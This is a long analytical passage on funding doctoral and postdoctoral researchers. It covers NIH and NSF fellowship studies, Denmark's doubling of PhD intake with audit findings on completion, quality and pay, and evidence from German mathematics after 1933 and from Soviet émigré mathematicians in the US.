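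The four mainly proposed moving doctoral students gradually off research grants and onto training grants and fellowships, so that federal agencies could control the number of students, which they wanted to reduce. They would have let foreign students hold training grants, which the rules prohibited. They also wanted NIH to pay postdocs more, limit the years it would support them, and help laboratories employ more permanent staff scientists. To make budgets more predictable, they asked Congress to consider a rolling five-year plan. They accepted that research would cost more and laboratories would shrink.

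About 30 scientific leaders then reviewed these proposals. They agreed on the problems but not the solutions, and cutting the number of PhD students was especially controversial, according to *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US*.

### Funding a student and funding a laboratory

A foundation that offers 50 fellowships knows how many students it is supporting, and it can offer 30 the next year if jobs are scarce. If it funds 50 laboratories instead, the professors decide how many students they need. When the foundation cuts their grants, the professors still have experiments to finish and will look for money elsewhere, competing with some of their former students.

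Romer proposed fellowships to increase the supply of scientists, while Alberts and colleagues proposed them to restrain it. Both proposals make sense, because a fellowship scheme lets the funder raise or lower that supply. The funder then has to forecast how many researchers the field will need, which nobody managed to do for physics.

A laboratory grant, on the other hand, pays for much of what a student needs besides a stipend, including equipment, materials and a project. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari's results for research assistants also suggest that moving students onto fellowships could reduce the share who take research jobs. That might be acceptable in biomedicine, which already has too many candidates for research posts, but it would matter more in a field that is short of researchers.

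### Do the surplus graduates waste their training?

Most people who don't become professors find other skilled work. More of the elite postdocs of 1992–94 went into industry than into tenured research posts at universities. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* argues that people who worry about academic jobs tend to overlook how many scientists industry hired. Many of those scientists were presumably still doing biomedical research, so a government that pays for doctorates to improve medicine has no reason to count them as lost.

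Alberts and colleagues largely accepted that the skills were useful outside academia. Only 20% of recent PhDs held academic posts, so they wanted universities to prepare students for careers in policy, business, law and teaching. About half of the scientists who take one long-running fellowship in the US government stay in policy work. But the fellowship has only a few hundred places a year, and American universities award about 8,000 doctorates a year in the biological sciences. Alberts and colleagues also thought that a growing number of graduates were in jobs that made little use of their long training.

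The reply is more convincing for people who leave straight after the doctorate than for those who first spend years as postdocs. In 2014 the United States had more than 40,000 biomedical postdocs, and their salaries were low for people with so much education. Heggeness and colleagues cite a study which found that people who took a biomedical postdoc earned less over their lifetimes than people who skipped it. The 1992–94 group also had lucky timing, looking for permanent jobs during both the NIH doubling and a biotechnology boom.

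Doctoral admissions fell after the federal research cuts of 2025. This will eventually reduce the number of graduates competing for posts, but it does not help those already trained, who now face a 10% success rate for NIH grant applications.

### What a training award does for a postdoc

The doubling shows what happens to a whole system, but too much changed at once to isolate the effect of a training award on the person who receives it. The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren found a way to measure that effect for NIH's postdoctoral fellowships. Reviewers used to score each application from 100 (the best) to 500. In principle, NIH then funded applicants in order of score until the money ran out.

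Suppose ten people apply and NIH can afford four fellowships. The fourth applicant may rank above the fifth only because one reviewer scored generously. If people just above the line go on to publish more than people just below it, the fellowship is probably the reason. One pair is too few to show this, but NIH has records of thousands of applications. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. Its main advantage is that it reduces the selection problem that affects most funders' figures.

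Jacob and Lefgren's estimate of about one extra publication in five years was a 20% increase for a postdoc. A standard NIH research grant added 1.2 publications for an established scientist, but Graddy-Reed and colleagues note that this was an increase of only 7%. Those percentages imply that, without the funding, postdocs would have published about five papers and established scientists about 17.

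However, NIH staff can pass over a well-scored application in favour of one that better fits their institute's priorities. Heggeness and colleagues examined applications from 1996 to 2008 and found that about one in eight decisions did not follow the scores. They concluded that Jacob and Lefgren's method was invalid for these fellowships. That seems too strong as a general rule, because economists can allow for exceptions if the chance of an award still drops sharply at the cutoff. But the method cannot work if an institute uses so much discretion that it has no real cutoff.

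Heggeness and colleagues instead matched winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. Before matching, 20.4% of the winners in their sample later won an R01 or equivalent grant, compared with 12.2% of the others, a gap of 8.2 percentage points. Matching reduced the gap to between 2.6 and 4.6 points, so roughly half of the apparent benefit came from differences between the applicants. The remaining estimate may still be too high, since staff read the full applications and could favour people who looked promising in ways that the scores and records don't capture.

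Results from other countries are less encouraging. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President’s Grants for Young Scientists* compared young Russian medical researchers who won grants with rejected applicants and found no effect on their publications or citations. Pooling the data with studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark gave a small positive effect, but the paper attributes this to productive young scientists maturing, with or without a grant.

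### Why doctoral students may be different

Unlike a postdoc, a new doctoral student has not yet finished a doctorate or decided to stay in research afterwards, so a fellowship could affect whether the student finishes as well as how much he or she publishes. It could also do harm by taking the student off a professor's project before he or she has learned to run one.

Rejected applicants for NIH's postdoctoral fellowships often take a postdoc position on a professor's grant instead, so the estimates mostly compare postdocs funded by fellowships with postdocs funded by professors' grants.

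The closest equivalent for doctoral students is Graddy-Reed and colleagues' comparison of winners and honourable mentions in NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program. They used awards from 1995 to 2005, matched the two groups on pre-competition characteristics, and followed each person for 16 years. Winning raised the chance of completing the PhD by 2.5 percentage points and the chance of taking a postdoctoral post by 5.7 points. It had no statistically significant effect on the chance that a graduate's first job was tenure-track.

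Winners also published more and co-authored with their supervisors more often. This is some reassurance that a fellowship doesn't cut students off from the professor meant to train them.

An increase of 2.5 percentage points means one extra completed doctorate for every 40 awards. At the current $159,000 each, 40 awards cost about $6.4 million. This greatly overstates the cost of an additional PhD, because many of the awards free assistantships for other students. Still, a funder that gives fellowships to students whom universities already want should expect a modest effect on those students' careers. The effect could be much larger in a young field with few assistantships, where students without a fellowship might choose a different subject or not do a doctorate.

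### Paying established scientists to change topic

A funder that wants more research on a neglected subject could persuade existing scientists to work on it instead of waiting for new graduates. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much this costs. The NIH sometimes reserves money for topics it considers neglected and invites applications. Myers used software to measure how closely each invitation matched a scientist's earlier papers, then examined how the match and the money on offer affected who applied.

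The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) shows that scientists responded to money, but much more to how close a topic was to their existing work. NIH had to offer about four times as much grant money to make a scientist as willing to take on a topic one standard deviation further from their past work. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the extra money at $1 million a year.

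One standard deviation is a short distance between projects. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a close next project. A DNA vaccine for monkeys against a relative of HIV would be one standard deviation further away. An outsider would probably say the scientist had not changed fields.

The cost of changing topics is partly practical, because a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost over $100,000 and a specialist's knowledge may be less useful on a new topic. Scientists also prefer some topics to others. The estimate of this cost may be too high for an attractive new subject, since NIH's special invitations tend to cover areas that scientists have avoided, and too low for someone who would have to change discipline.

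For $1 million a year, a funder could support about 19 doctoral students at NSF's rate of $53,000. But an established scientist can begin work and supervise students immediately, while a new student needs about five years to graduate. The $1 million also pays for experiments, as well as compensating the scientist for moving. Myers found that the scientists who applied for targeted grants seemed more productive, perhaps enough to outweigh the extra cost.

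Doctoral students have no laboratory or publication record tied to another topic, so they should be much cheaper to redirect than established researchers. They still need a supervisor who knows the new subject, and someone may have to pay the supervisor to move into it first.

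## Denmark: a doubling of doctoral intake between 2003 and 2010

Denmark's parliament decided how many doctoral students it wanted and paid universities to recruit them, whereas the number of American biomedical trainees grew largely as a by-product of research grants. About 1,200 people started a Danish PhD in 2003 and about 2,600 in 2010.

### How parliament raised the numbers

A Danish PhD normally takes three years after a master's degree, and most students are salaried employees of their university. In 2004 parliament agreed to raise the yearly intake by about 500 students. It added another 700 in 2006, as part of a wider research deal called the Globalisation Agreement, and set a target of 2,400 new students a year by 2010. It wanted most of the new students to be in natural science, technology and health.

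The national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, examined the expansion while it was still under way. According to its report, *Beretning til Statsrevisorerne om satsningen på ph.d.-uddannelse* (2011), the government expected many university researchers to retire and companies to need more highly trained staff. Denmark also awarded only about half as many doctorates per inhabitant as Sweden or Finland. The ministry never examined why those two countries trained more people, or what they had gained from it.

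Parliament set aside an extra DKK 4.8 billion (about €650 million) for 2005 to 2012. A doctorate paid for by an outside funder cost DKK 2.2 to 2.4 million, so the extra money would have covered 2,000 to 2,200 doctorates in full. From 2005 to 2010 alone, universities admitted about 3,500 more doctoral students than they would have at the 2004 rate, so universities and other funders must have paid a good part of the cost. The ministry told the auditors that it didn't know exactly what a doctorate cost.

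| New doctoral students | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | Share of growth, 2006–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 334 | 391 | 545 | 753 | 34% |
| Technology | 308 | 314 | 536 | 662 | 33% |
| Health | 390 | 475 | 546 | 663 | 18% |
| Social science | 164 | 219 | 230 | 285 | 6% |
| Humanities | 171 | 141 | 200 | 229 | 8% |
| All | 1,367 | 1,540 | 2,057 | 2,592 | 100% |

The universities beat the overall target, and 85% of the growth from 2006 to 2010 was in the three priority areas.

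Parliament also changed how universities organised doctoral training. In 2007 and 2008 universities replaced a patchwork of research schools with 53 PhD schools, each with a head responsible for the quality of its doctorates. These schools are mostly administrative, and students still work in ordinary departments. In 2010 the smallest school had 10 students and the largest had 955.

Rigsrevisionen checked 90 students' study plans at ten of the schools. The rules required schools to approve a plan within three months of the student starting, but for a third of the plans they took more than four and a half months. Only about half of the schools set an amount of supervision for each student. The school that did best had just under 100 students, who reported every six months how many hours of supervision they had received. The auditors had no data to show whether better-run schools produced better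 researchers.

### A thin forecast of demand

In 2004 the ministry predicted that by 2010 Denmark would be short of 2,800 people with PhDs in the priority areas. Rigsrevisionen couldn't see clearly how the ministry had arrived at this number. For private employers, the ministry assumed that demand would keep growing as it had between 1996 and 2001. It also counted every PhD holder with a job as evidence of demand for PhDs, even if the job didn't use their doctoral training.

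The ministry did no further analysis before parliament added the 700 extra students in 2006. By 2010 it expected universities to produce about 2,100 PhDs a year from 2015. It subtracted the number that universities would hire as assistant professors and assumed that the private sector would employ the remaining 1,500 or so a year, three times as many as in 2011. The American warnings of the 1980s about a shortage of scientists had a similar flaw.

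*Denmark evaluates impacts 10 years after milestone PHD expansion*, a summary by ACA, a European association for university cooperation, puts the graduates' employment rate at 94%. According to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *The Danish PhD programme* (2017), 37% work in the private sector, the highest share in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If 37% of 2,100 new graduates joined companies each year, that would be about 780 people, roughly half the number in the forecast.

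Public employers hired many of the others. A University of Copenhagen analysis (2020) covers people who earned PhDs there between 2008 and 2017. Of the Danish graduates who found jobs, 33% started in hospitals and 31% in universities. The university has a large health faculty, so the hospital share is probably lower nationally.

A high employment rate among PhDs is weak evidence that Denmark needed more of them, since people with master's degrees also found work easily. When the auditors had the ministry compare the two groups again, the employment rate was only slightly higher for PhDs.

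### Recruiting from abroad

In health, universities filled the new places mostly by persuading more Danish graduates to stay on, rather than by recruiting abroad. The number of Danish students starting a health PhD equalled 25% of the number finishing a master's degree in 2003 and about 40% in 2009. Rigsrevisionen warned that recruiting so many could bring in students who would struggle to finish, and would leave fewer graduates for other employers.

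Foreign students made up about 15% of the intake in natural science and technology in 2000 and 30% in 2009. The ministry did not check in 2006 whether the universities would depend on them. The auditors worried that Denmark might end up training researchers for other countries. University Post's *International researchers leave Denmark after PhD* describes politicians who shared this fear.

The figures behind this warning were poor. The register showed 20 foreign PhD holders leaving Denmark in 2009, compared with 6 in 2001, but the ministry thought the real numbers were higher because some foreign students had no valid identity number. The auditors also cited a Swedish study which found that 44% of foreign PhD graduates were still in Sweden five years later, compared with 91% of Swedish graduates.

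Universities then corrected the register. Rigsrevisionen's follow-up, *Notat til Statsrevisorerne om beretning om satsningen på ph.d.-uddannelse* (2014), reported that about 70% of the foreign students who graduated between 2009 and 2011 had jobs in Denmark in their first year, and 15% had gone abroad. Many left later. According to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science, 41% of the foreign graduates of 2009 were still in Denmark five years after graduating, up from 21% for the graduates of 2000.

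The number of people leaving can rise even while a larger share stays. If 100 foreign students graduate and 21% stay, 79 leave. If 250 graduate and 41% stay, about 148 leave, but the number who stay has risen from 21 to about 103. The auditors' count of departures therefore could not show whether retention was getting worse.

Most of the 2009 graduates had started around 2005, before the largest increases in intake, so the 41% doesn't measure how many of the later students stayed. Those who did stay often went to work in higher education. Among Copenhagen's foreign graduates with a registered job, 46% started there, compared with 31% of Danes.

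### Did more students drop out?

The completion rates in the audit and the later evaluation appear to conflict. Rigsrevisionen reported in 2011 that only 72% of students had finished after six years. The evaluation found a completion rate of 89%, according to University Post's *PhDs in Denmark have got better*.

Most of the gap comes from how each figure counts slow students. Of those who started in 2003, 72% had finished by 2009, 10% had dropped out and 18% were still enrolled. If everyone still enrolled eventually finished, the completion rate would reach 90%. The 72% covers students who started before the expansion, so the expansion can't have caused it.

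The corrected register allows a better comparison. It shows what had happened to each year's students five years after they started.

| Started in | Students | Finished | Still enrolled | Dropped out | Finished, as a share of those who had finished or dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1,219 | 70% | 19% | 10% | 87% |
| 2005 | 1,389 | 75% | 16% | 9% | 89% |
| 2007 | 1,877 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 88% |

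The number of new doctoral students rose by 54% between 2003 and 2007. The share who dropped out did not increase, and a slightly larger share finished on time. This is some of the best evidence from Denmark, because it covers nearly all students and doesn't depend on opinion. It suggests that universities could supervise the extra students at least well enough for them to finish their doctorates.

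The new PhD schools may have helped the 2007 students, which would hide some harm from larger intakes. Rigsrevisionen had no five-year results for students who started in 2010, when the intake was another 38% larger. The completion rate could also have stayed stable because examiners became more willing to pass weak theses.

### Asking supervisors and examiners about quality

In 2016 the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science sent questionnaires to 8,433 doctoral students, 5,988 supervisors and 4,106 foreign academics who had assessed Danish theses. Almost 9,000 people, a little under half, contributed, according to its report *The quality and relevance of the Danish PhD programme* (2017). Before the expansion, critics had doubted that Denmark had enough suitable candidates, according to Times Higher Education's coverage of the results.

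Among the supervisors, 24% thought students' academic level was higher than ten years earlier, 48% thought it was the same and 16% thought it was lower. These opinions are poor evidence of a change in level, even though supervisors know their students' work well. Supervisors train the students and often help to select them, so a low rating would reflect on their own work. They also benefit from having more students to do research. Finally, they had to compare current students with their memories of students from a decade before, which newer supervisors could not do from experience.

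The foreign examiners, who had less at stake, rated 29% of theses as very good and 47% as good, compared with 23% and 45% in a similar survey in 1999. The combined share rose from 68% to 76% while the number of theses grew rapidly. The surveys were 17 years apart, so examiners' standards may have changed, and examiners never see the work of students who drop out. Even so, a serious fall in quality across the country would probably have lowered their ratings.

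Eske Willerslev, a geneticist at the University of Copenhagen, complained in 2012 that universities were admitting people unsuited to a PhD. When University Post showed him the survey results, he said he had been wrong. He explained that he had once supervised 14 students at once and found their quality uneven. He added that the effect could differ between fields in ways the survey had missed, and that a supervisor with too many students can't guide any of them properly.

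Willerslev also thought that highly motivated foreign students might have raised the average. If so, Denmark kept up its standards partly by choosing from a much larger pool of applicants, and an expansion limited to Danish students might have turned out worse.

In 2016 Søren Bregenholt, a research and development manager at the drug company Novo Nordisk, said that Denmark was training too many PhDs and that they were not scientifically competitive with those from countries such as Britain and Sweden. This is one manager's opinion, but the ministry had wanted more researchers partly for drug companies like his.

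### Doctors who published less after their PhDs

*Low immediate scientific yield of the PhD among medical doctors* (Fosbøl, Fosbøl and colleagues, 2016) traced the publications of 2,686 Danish doctors who earned PhDs between 1995 and 2013. About two-thirds became inactive within a year of graduating, according to the abstract, or within two years, according to the main text. At first glance, this suggests that much of their doctoral training went to waste.

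Fosbøl and colleagues counted doctors as "inactive" from the first time they went 12 months without a new paper in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Doctors stayed in that category even if they published again soon afterwards. Only 3.4% never published another paper after the PhD.

The typical graduate published a little over one paper a year. If a graduate publishes one paper a year on average, at random times, each gap between papers has a 37% chance of lasting more than a year. The chance that none of five gaps lasts that long is about 10%, so this measure would classify most such graduates as inactive even though they had never stopped doing research.

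Only 10 to 15% of the doctors were publishing as first or last author 8 to 12 years after the PhD. In medicine, the last author is usually the senior researcher who led the work. Few of these doctors, then, seem to have become the research leaders that a field needs to train its next generation.

The study provides little evidence about the expansion, however. A medical PhD took four years on average, so someone who started in 2006 would have graduated around 2010. Only 29% of the doctors graduated in 2010 or later, and the study followed those graduates for less than four years. It mostly describes an older problem. Danish hospitals favour applicants with research experience for popular specialties such as cardiology, so some doctors have a reason to take a PhD even if they don't want to do research afterwards.

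Expansion could still have made this problem worse. Rømer, Hansen and Helge (2020) note in *An analysis of the productivity and impact of clinical PhD theses* that the number of PhDs Danish health faculties awarded each year rose by almost 200% in two decades, and that this led people to question doctors' motives for doing one. If hospitals use the PhD to rank applicants, each extra doctor who has one puts more pressure on the others to get one, and a funder would then be paying for competition over hospital jobs.

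### What employers paid for a PhD

Pay gives some idea of whether employers valued the extra training. In 2010 the ministry reported that people with PhDs earned about 20% more than comparable people with master's degrees. It compared both groups five years after their last degree, when the PhD holders had at least three more years of experience, including paid work as doctoral students.

Rigsrevisionen asked the ministry to count from the master's degree for both groups. The advantage became much smaller and less consistent, and in health the PhD holders earned less. The ministry objected that the new method mixed recent PhD graduates with people who had finished years before. Both methods have faults, but the first clearly exaggerates what the degree is worth.

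A 2014 study by the Danish think tank DEA compared private-sector PhD graduates in natural and health science with people who had similar work experience. According to the University of Copenhagen's summary of the study, the PhD graduates earned about 6% less in their first year and 7% more five years later.

The 2017 evaluation put the earnings gain from a PhD over a whole career at 3 to 4%. The largest gains were in social science and the humanities, at DKK 1.7 million and DKK 1.2 million, according to University Post. Those were the two areas that parliament had not prioritised. If Denmark had been desperately short of scientists and engineers, employers should have paid them the larger premium. Universities may have trained enough of them to keep salaries down, or the shortage may have been smaller than the ministry predicted.

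According to ACA's summary, the evaluation found that, for society as a whole, the gains in income roughly equalled the cost of the training. That calculation leaves out the value of the research, which was the main reason for the programme. None of these studies had a comparison group that could show how much research Denmark would have produced without the extra students.

### From expansion to modest cuts

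In 2012 the government decided to keep the intake at its new level, and by 2017 it had fallen only slightly. *Kvalitetssikring af ph.d.-uddannelser* (2017), by the universities' association Danske Universiteter, puts the intake at about 2,400 a year.

Some universities cut back further. The University of Copenhagen lowered its own target from 930 to 820 students a year in 2013, and from 2016 it had to save DKK 105 million on doctoral training. Its intake fell from 959 in 2014 to 789 in 2017, still well above the 645 in 2008. Outside funders were involved in 51% of its new doctoral places in 2008 and 73% in 2017. The university could therefore keep many places without paying for them, but had less control over their subjects.

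Danish students fared much better when the expansion ended than American physicists did after 1970. Parliament had committed money for several years, the government maintained doctoral intake when that commitment ended, and the later cuts were gradual.

### Why a country can expand more easily than a young field

Denmark already had thousands of people who could supervise. Judging by the number of questionnaires the ministry sent to each group in 2016, there were about 1.4 students per supervisor. Many students have more than one supervisor, so the real workload was heavier, but probably still lighter than the four students per professor at ARPA's materials laboratories. When the ministry asked, universities could say they had enough supervisors to meet the targets because they were spreading the extra students over hundreds of existing research groups. A field with 20 supervisors cannot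 place more students once those 20 have as many as they can take.

Many more careers also count as successes for a country than for a small field. A Danish engineer who moves from optics to medical devices still adds to Danish research, whereas a small field loses a researcher who makes a similar move. However, a foreign graduate who leaves Copenhagen for a laboratory in Germany is a loss to Denmark but not to a funder who cares about the subject, as long as the graduate keeps working on it.

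Even in Denmark, some PhD schools had too few students and researchers in a subject to run specialised courses. Rigsrevisionen found that two of the ten schools it examined had not yet decided how to provide them. The humanities deans agreed to share courses nationwide. A young field with students scattered over many universities could do the same fairly cheaply, but it would still need a supervisor at each one.

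## Mathematics: what happened when supervisors left and when new researchers arrived

Denmark's parliament expanded doctorates in subjects where it expected demand to grow, and the Whitaker Foundation chose a field it thought promising, so those fields might have grown without the money. Sudden political events give cleaner evidence because nobody causes them with a field's prospects in mind. The Nazis dismissed mathematicians regardless of how well their students were likely to do, and the Soviet Union collapsed for reasons unrelated to the prospects of American work on differential equations.

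Economists have used both events to study mathematics. Mathematicians need little equipment, so the effect of people is easier to separate from the effect of laboratories than it was at ARPA's universities. Mathematicians also keep unusually good records of who published what and who supervised whom.

### German doctoral students after 1933

In April 1933 a law let the Nazi government remove Jewish and politically unwelcome civil servants, including university professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost about 18% of their mathematics professors. Göttingen lost Richard Courant and Emmy Noether, two of the world's most eminent mathematicians, while some other departments lost nobody.

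In *Quality Matters*, the economist Fabian Waldinger (2010) compared doctoral students at the two kinds of department before and after the dismissals. He measured a department's quality mainly by how often other researchers cited its professors.

Suppose, for example, that half the students at each of two departments published their dissertations in a leading journal before 1933. Afterwards the share falls to 35% at the department that lost professors and to 48% at the other. Something that affected the whole country presumably caused the two-point fall at the second department. The share at the first department falls by 13 points more, probably because of the dismissals.

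Waldinger found that an increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points. It raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points and the chance of ever being cited by 16 points. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average department and one better than five-sixths of the others.

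These effects are much larger than those of NSF's graduate fellowships. But the German estimates come from departments that suddenly got worse. A student whose supervisor leaves halfway through a doctorate has their work disrupted and is also left in a weaker department, so a funder that improves a department by the same amount might gain less.

The effect on professorships also may not be a net gain. If a country has a fixed number of chairs, better training helps one student win a chair that another would have had, and sending every student to a better department would not create more. The effect on publications is more encouraging for a funder, although space in top journals is limited too.

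### Students per professor

The dismissals left the remaining professors with more students each, as happens when a funder adds doctoral places without adding supervisors. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), Waldinger said he had ruled out that the harm came only from having fewer professors with more students each. The students who suffered most had worked with highly cited professors. Who supervised a student apparently mattered more than how many other students that person supervised.

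This is reassuring about modest increases in the number of students. If the number of students stays the same, losing 18% of professors raises the average number of students per professor by about 22%, so a professor with four students would have about five. Doubling the number of places would give the same professor eight, and Waldinger's result provides little evidence about the effect of an increase that large.

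Another study of mathematicians, described in The Scientist's *New scientists, better mentors?*, suggests that the number of students a mentor trains does matter. Students were more likely to train many students of their own if their mentors had trained few people, or had trained many but were early in their careers. This evidence is weaker because no outside event determined who got which mentor, and mentors who accept few students may choose them more carefully. Still, it suggests that a young field shouldn't discount its less experienced supervisors.

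Waldinger concluded that governments should concentrate doctorates in large programmes at a few very good universities. His results support sending students to strong supervisors, but concentrating students goes beyond them, because if a few departments take all the students, each supervisor may have far more than any of the German professors had.

### Why departments took decades to recover

Established professors coped much better than students. Waldinger's companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of the local department did not affect professors' productivity, but the quality of their co-authors did. A professor can work with people at other universities, whereas a new doctoral student usually knows only the people in the department.

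Waldinger reports on the LSE blog that losing 10% of its faculty reduced a science department's output by 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings to Allied bombing reduced output by only 0.05. Almost 50 years later, departments that had lost faculty under the Nazis were still producing less research.

If the remaining professors published as much as before, the lasting damage must have come mostly from who replaced those who left. In Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*, Waldinger says that when a department loses its stars, "the quality of hires collapses and does not recover." He suggests that the department may no longer be able to recognise good candidates, or to attract them. If the same holds when a field is growing, an excellent early supervisor contributes more than the students they train, because that person also helps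 to choose and attract the next supervisors.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

After the Soviet Union collapsed, over 1,000 of its mathematicians moved abroad. About a third of them, 336 people, settled in the United States. They published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for mathematicians who had been active in America before 1990.

Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), relied on the fact that Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different subjects. The Soviet authorities opened mathematicians' letters to foreign colleagues and restricted publication abroad, so Soviet mathematics developed largely on its own. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics. An American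 who studied integral equations therefore gained many new colleagues and competitors after 1991, while a statistician gained few. Hardly anyone had expected the collapse, so Americans had not chosen their subjects with it in mind.

The output of Americans in the Soviet specialties fell, even though they could now learn from the people who knew most about their problems. The quarter of American mathematicians whose interests overlapped most with Soviet mathematics had been publishing slightly more each year before 1990, but then published much less. They also wrote nearly a fifth fewer papers that ranked among the most-cited 10%.

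The influx of Soviet mathematicians did little harm to the typical American mathematician but seriously harmed a minority. Borjas and Doran calculate that an American whose interests overlapped completely with the Soviets' published 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 as a result, a loss of about a third of the average American's output. They apply this loss to the average American, which is misleading because hardly anyone's interests overlapped completely. On their scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the highest score among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63. The average among Americans who supervised doctoral students was 0.09, which implies a loss of 0.2 papers, or about 3%.

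Young mathematicians suffered most. Having research interests that overlapped with those of Soviet mathematicians made people with less than ten years' experience much more likely to stop publishing, but had little clear effect on most others. Young mathematicians whose university hired an émigré were about ten percentage points more likely to move elsewhere, usually to a university that produced much less research, while their older colleagues were no more likely to move. In 1991, 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed, an unprecedented rate, and the American Mathematical Society named competition from recent immigrants as a leading cause.

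### Did the total amount of mathematics rise?

Borjas and Doran predicted how many papers American mathematicians would have published without the émigrés, using one method for the 1990s and another for the whole period to 2008. In this table, "Americans" means mathematicians who were active before 1990.

| Papers a year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted without the émigrés | 9,482 | 7,548 |
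| Published by Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Published by émigrés in the US | 371 | 433 |
| Total published | 9,246 | 7,831 |

In the 1990s, the émigrés' papers did not quite make up for the shortfall in Americans' papers. Over the longer period, the total was 284 papers a year above the prediction, with a margin of error of about 330 either way. The émigrés may therefore have added nothing to the total, or every paper they wrote. Borjas and Doran are right that there is no evidence of a large increase, but their long-run figures don't rule one out.

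The predictions for the 1990s are rough, too. Americans whose work overlapped least with Soviet mathematics published 39% more than predicted, although few émigrés worked in their subjects. The table also leaves out everyone who had not published by the end of 1989, including young people who gave up before their first paper and students whom the émigrés trained.

Students with Soviet émigré advisers published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, even compared with students at the same university. But only 3% of students had a Soviet adviser, and the students of Americans with Soviet-style interests did worse after 1992. Borjas and Doran calculated that the losses outweighed the gains. The best students may have sought out the émigrés, so part of both effects could reflect how students and advisers chose each other.

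### Why a fixed number of posts matters

American universities hired Soviet mathematicians without creating many new posts. Mathematics departments that awarded PhDs employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. At the 82 strongest departments, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in American universities, and all of them refused.

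Suppose a newcomer who writes three papers a year gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone who writes two. If the other person stops doing research, the field gains one paper a year but no additional researchers. If a funder creates a second post so that both can work, the field gains one researcher and three papers a year.

Competition for posts can't be the whole explanation, though. The émigrés published four times as many papers as the average American, so total output should have risen if each émigré had replaced one average mathematician. Either they displaced unusually productive people or they also competed with mathematicians who kept their jobs. That competition may have been for space in journals, which print a limited number of papers, and for the attention of leading researchers, who have time to read only some of them.

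A comparison between countries suggests both kinds of competition mattered. Mathematicians in the Soviet specialties lost more output in countries that received more émigrés, and in countries whose mathematicians published mostly in international journals. The clearest results come from only ten countries, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Competition for journal space may be less severe now that researchers can post papers online, but readers' time is still scarce.

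### The spread of Soviet ideas

American mathematicians did learn from the newcomers. Persi Diaconis at Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to solve it. The Soviet mathematician Nicolai Reshetikhin then introduced him to Soviet work on similar problems. After 1990, Americans cited older Soviet papers about 40% more than expected from the earlier trend. Since these papers were already published, they must have become easier for Americans to obtain or understand.

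*Immigration and Ideas* (2015), by the economist Ina Ganguli, gives more direct evidence that émigrés spread ideas as well as taking jobs. After Russian scientists moved to the United States, Americans began to cite the émigrés' Soviet-era papers more than similar papers by other people. A comparison between overlapping and non-overlapping specialties could partly miss this effect if the ideas helped researchers in both.

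Americans who wrote papers with émigrés also avoided the fall in highly cited work, though they did not produce more of it than before. These Americans were not a random group, since émigrés probably preferred to work with successful people.

German chemists who fled to the United States in the 1930s had a more visible effect. Clarivate reports that American patents rose by 31% in the fields where these chemists worked, apparently because the chemists attracted new people to those fields. A plausible reason for the difference is that chemical companies could hire more inventors when there was more to invent, while mathematics departments had to wait for a vacancy. However, patents and papers are different measures, and nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two cases.

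### When the newcomers are doctoral students

The Soviet émigrés were experienced researchers who wanted jobs immediately, whereas funded doctoral students spend several years helping a supervisor before they compete for permanent posts.

China began to let students go abroad in 1978, and many enrolled in American mathematics doctorates. George Borjas, Kirk Doran and Ying Shen studied how this affected professors' research in *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China* (2015). The students were especially likely to work with professors of Chinese heritage, whose research output then rose substantially. Comparable professors without Chinese heritage supervised fewer students and published less, which almost exactly offset the rise in output.

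This evidence is encouraging for doctoral funding. Professors who gained students published more and those who lost students published less, so students seem to make their supervisors more productive. The gains and losses cancelled out because mathematics programmes stayed about the same size and the Chinese students took places that Americans would have had. Paying for extra places removes that particular limit.

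Eric Stuen, Ahmed Mobarak and Keith Maskus found a gain in total output in *Skilled Immigration and Innovation* (2012), which covers 2,300 American science and engineering departments from 1973 to 1998. They used economic shocks and policy changes in students' home countries that affected some departments more than others. If a currency crisis stops Indonesian families from paying for study abroad, for example, a department that usually recruits many Indonesians loses students for a reason unrelated to the quality of its research. If it publishes less afterwards than similar departments, the missing students are the likely cause.

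They found that doctoral students contributed significantly to their departments' research, and that foreign and American students contributed about equally. Most of these departments were outside mathematics. In a laboratory science, a professor with a grant and spare bench space can produce more papers by taking on a student, but a mathematician's student adds less to the professor's output.

A department's gain may not be a gain for the whole field, because some of its extra papers may take journal space from other departments. The study also measures only what students contribute during their training, so it can't show whether they later found research posts or displaced others who wanted them. In American biomedicine, for example, trainees were very useful to their laboratories but had poor prospects afterwards.

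### What changes when the number of posts is growing

The two results for students are consistent if the number of doctoral places limits the number of students and the number of research posts limits the number of researchers. Extra places can raise output during training if supervisors have time and useful projects for more students. After graduation, the extra people raise output only if they find new posts or are much better than the people they replace.

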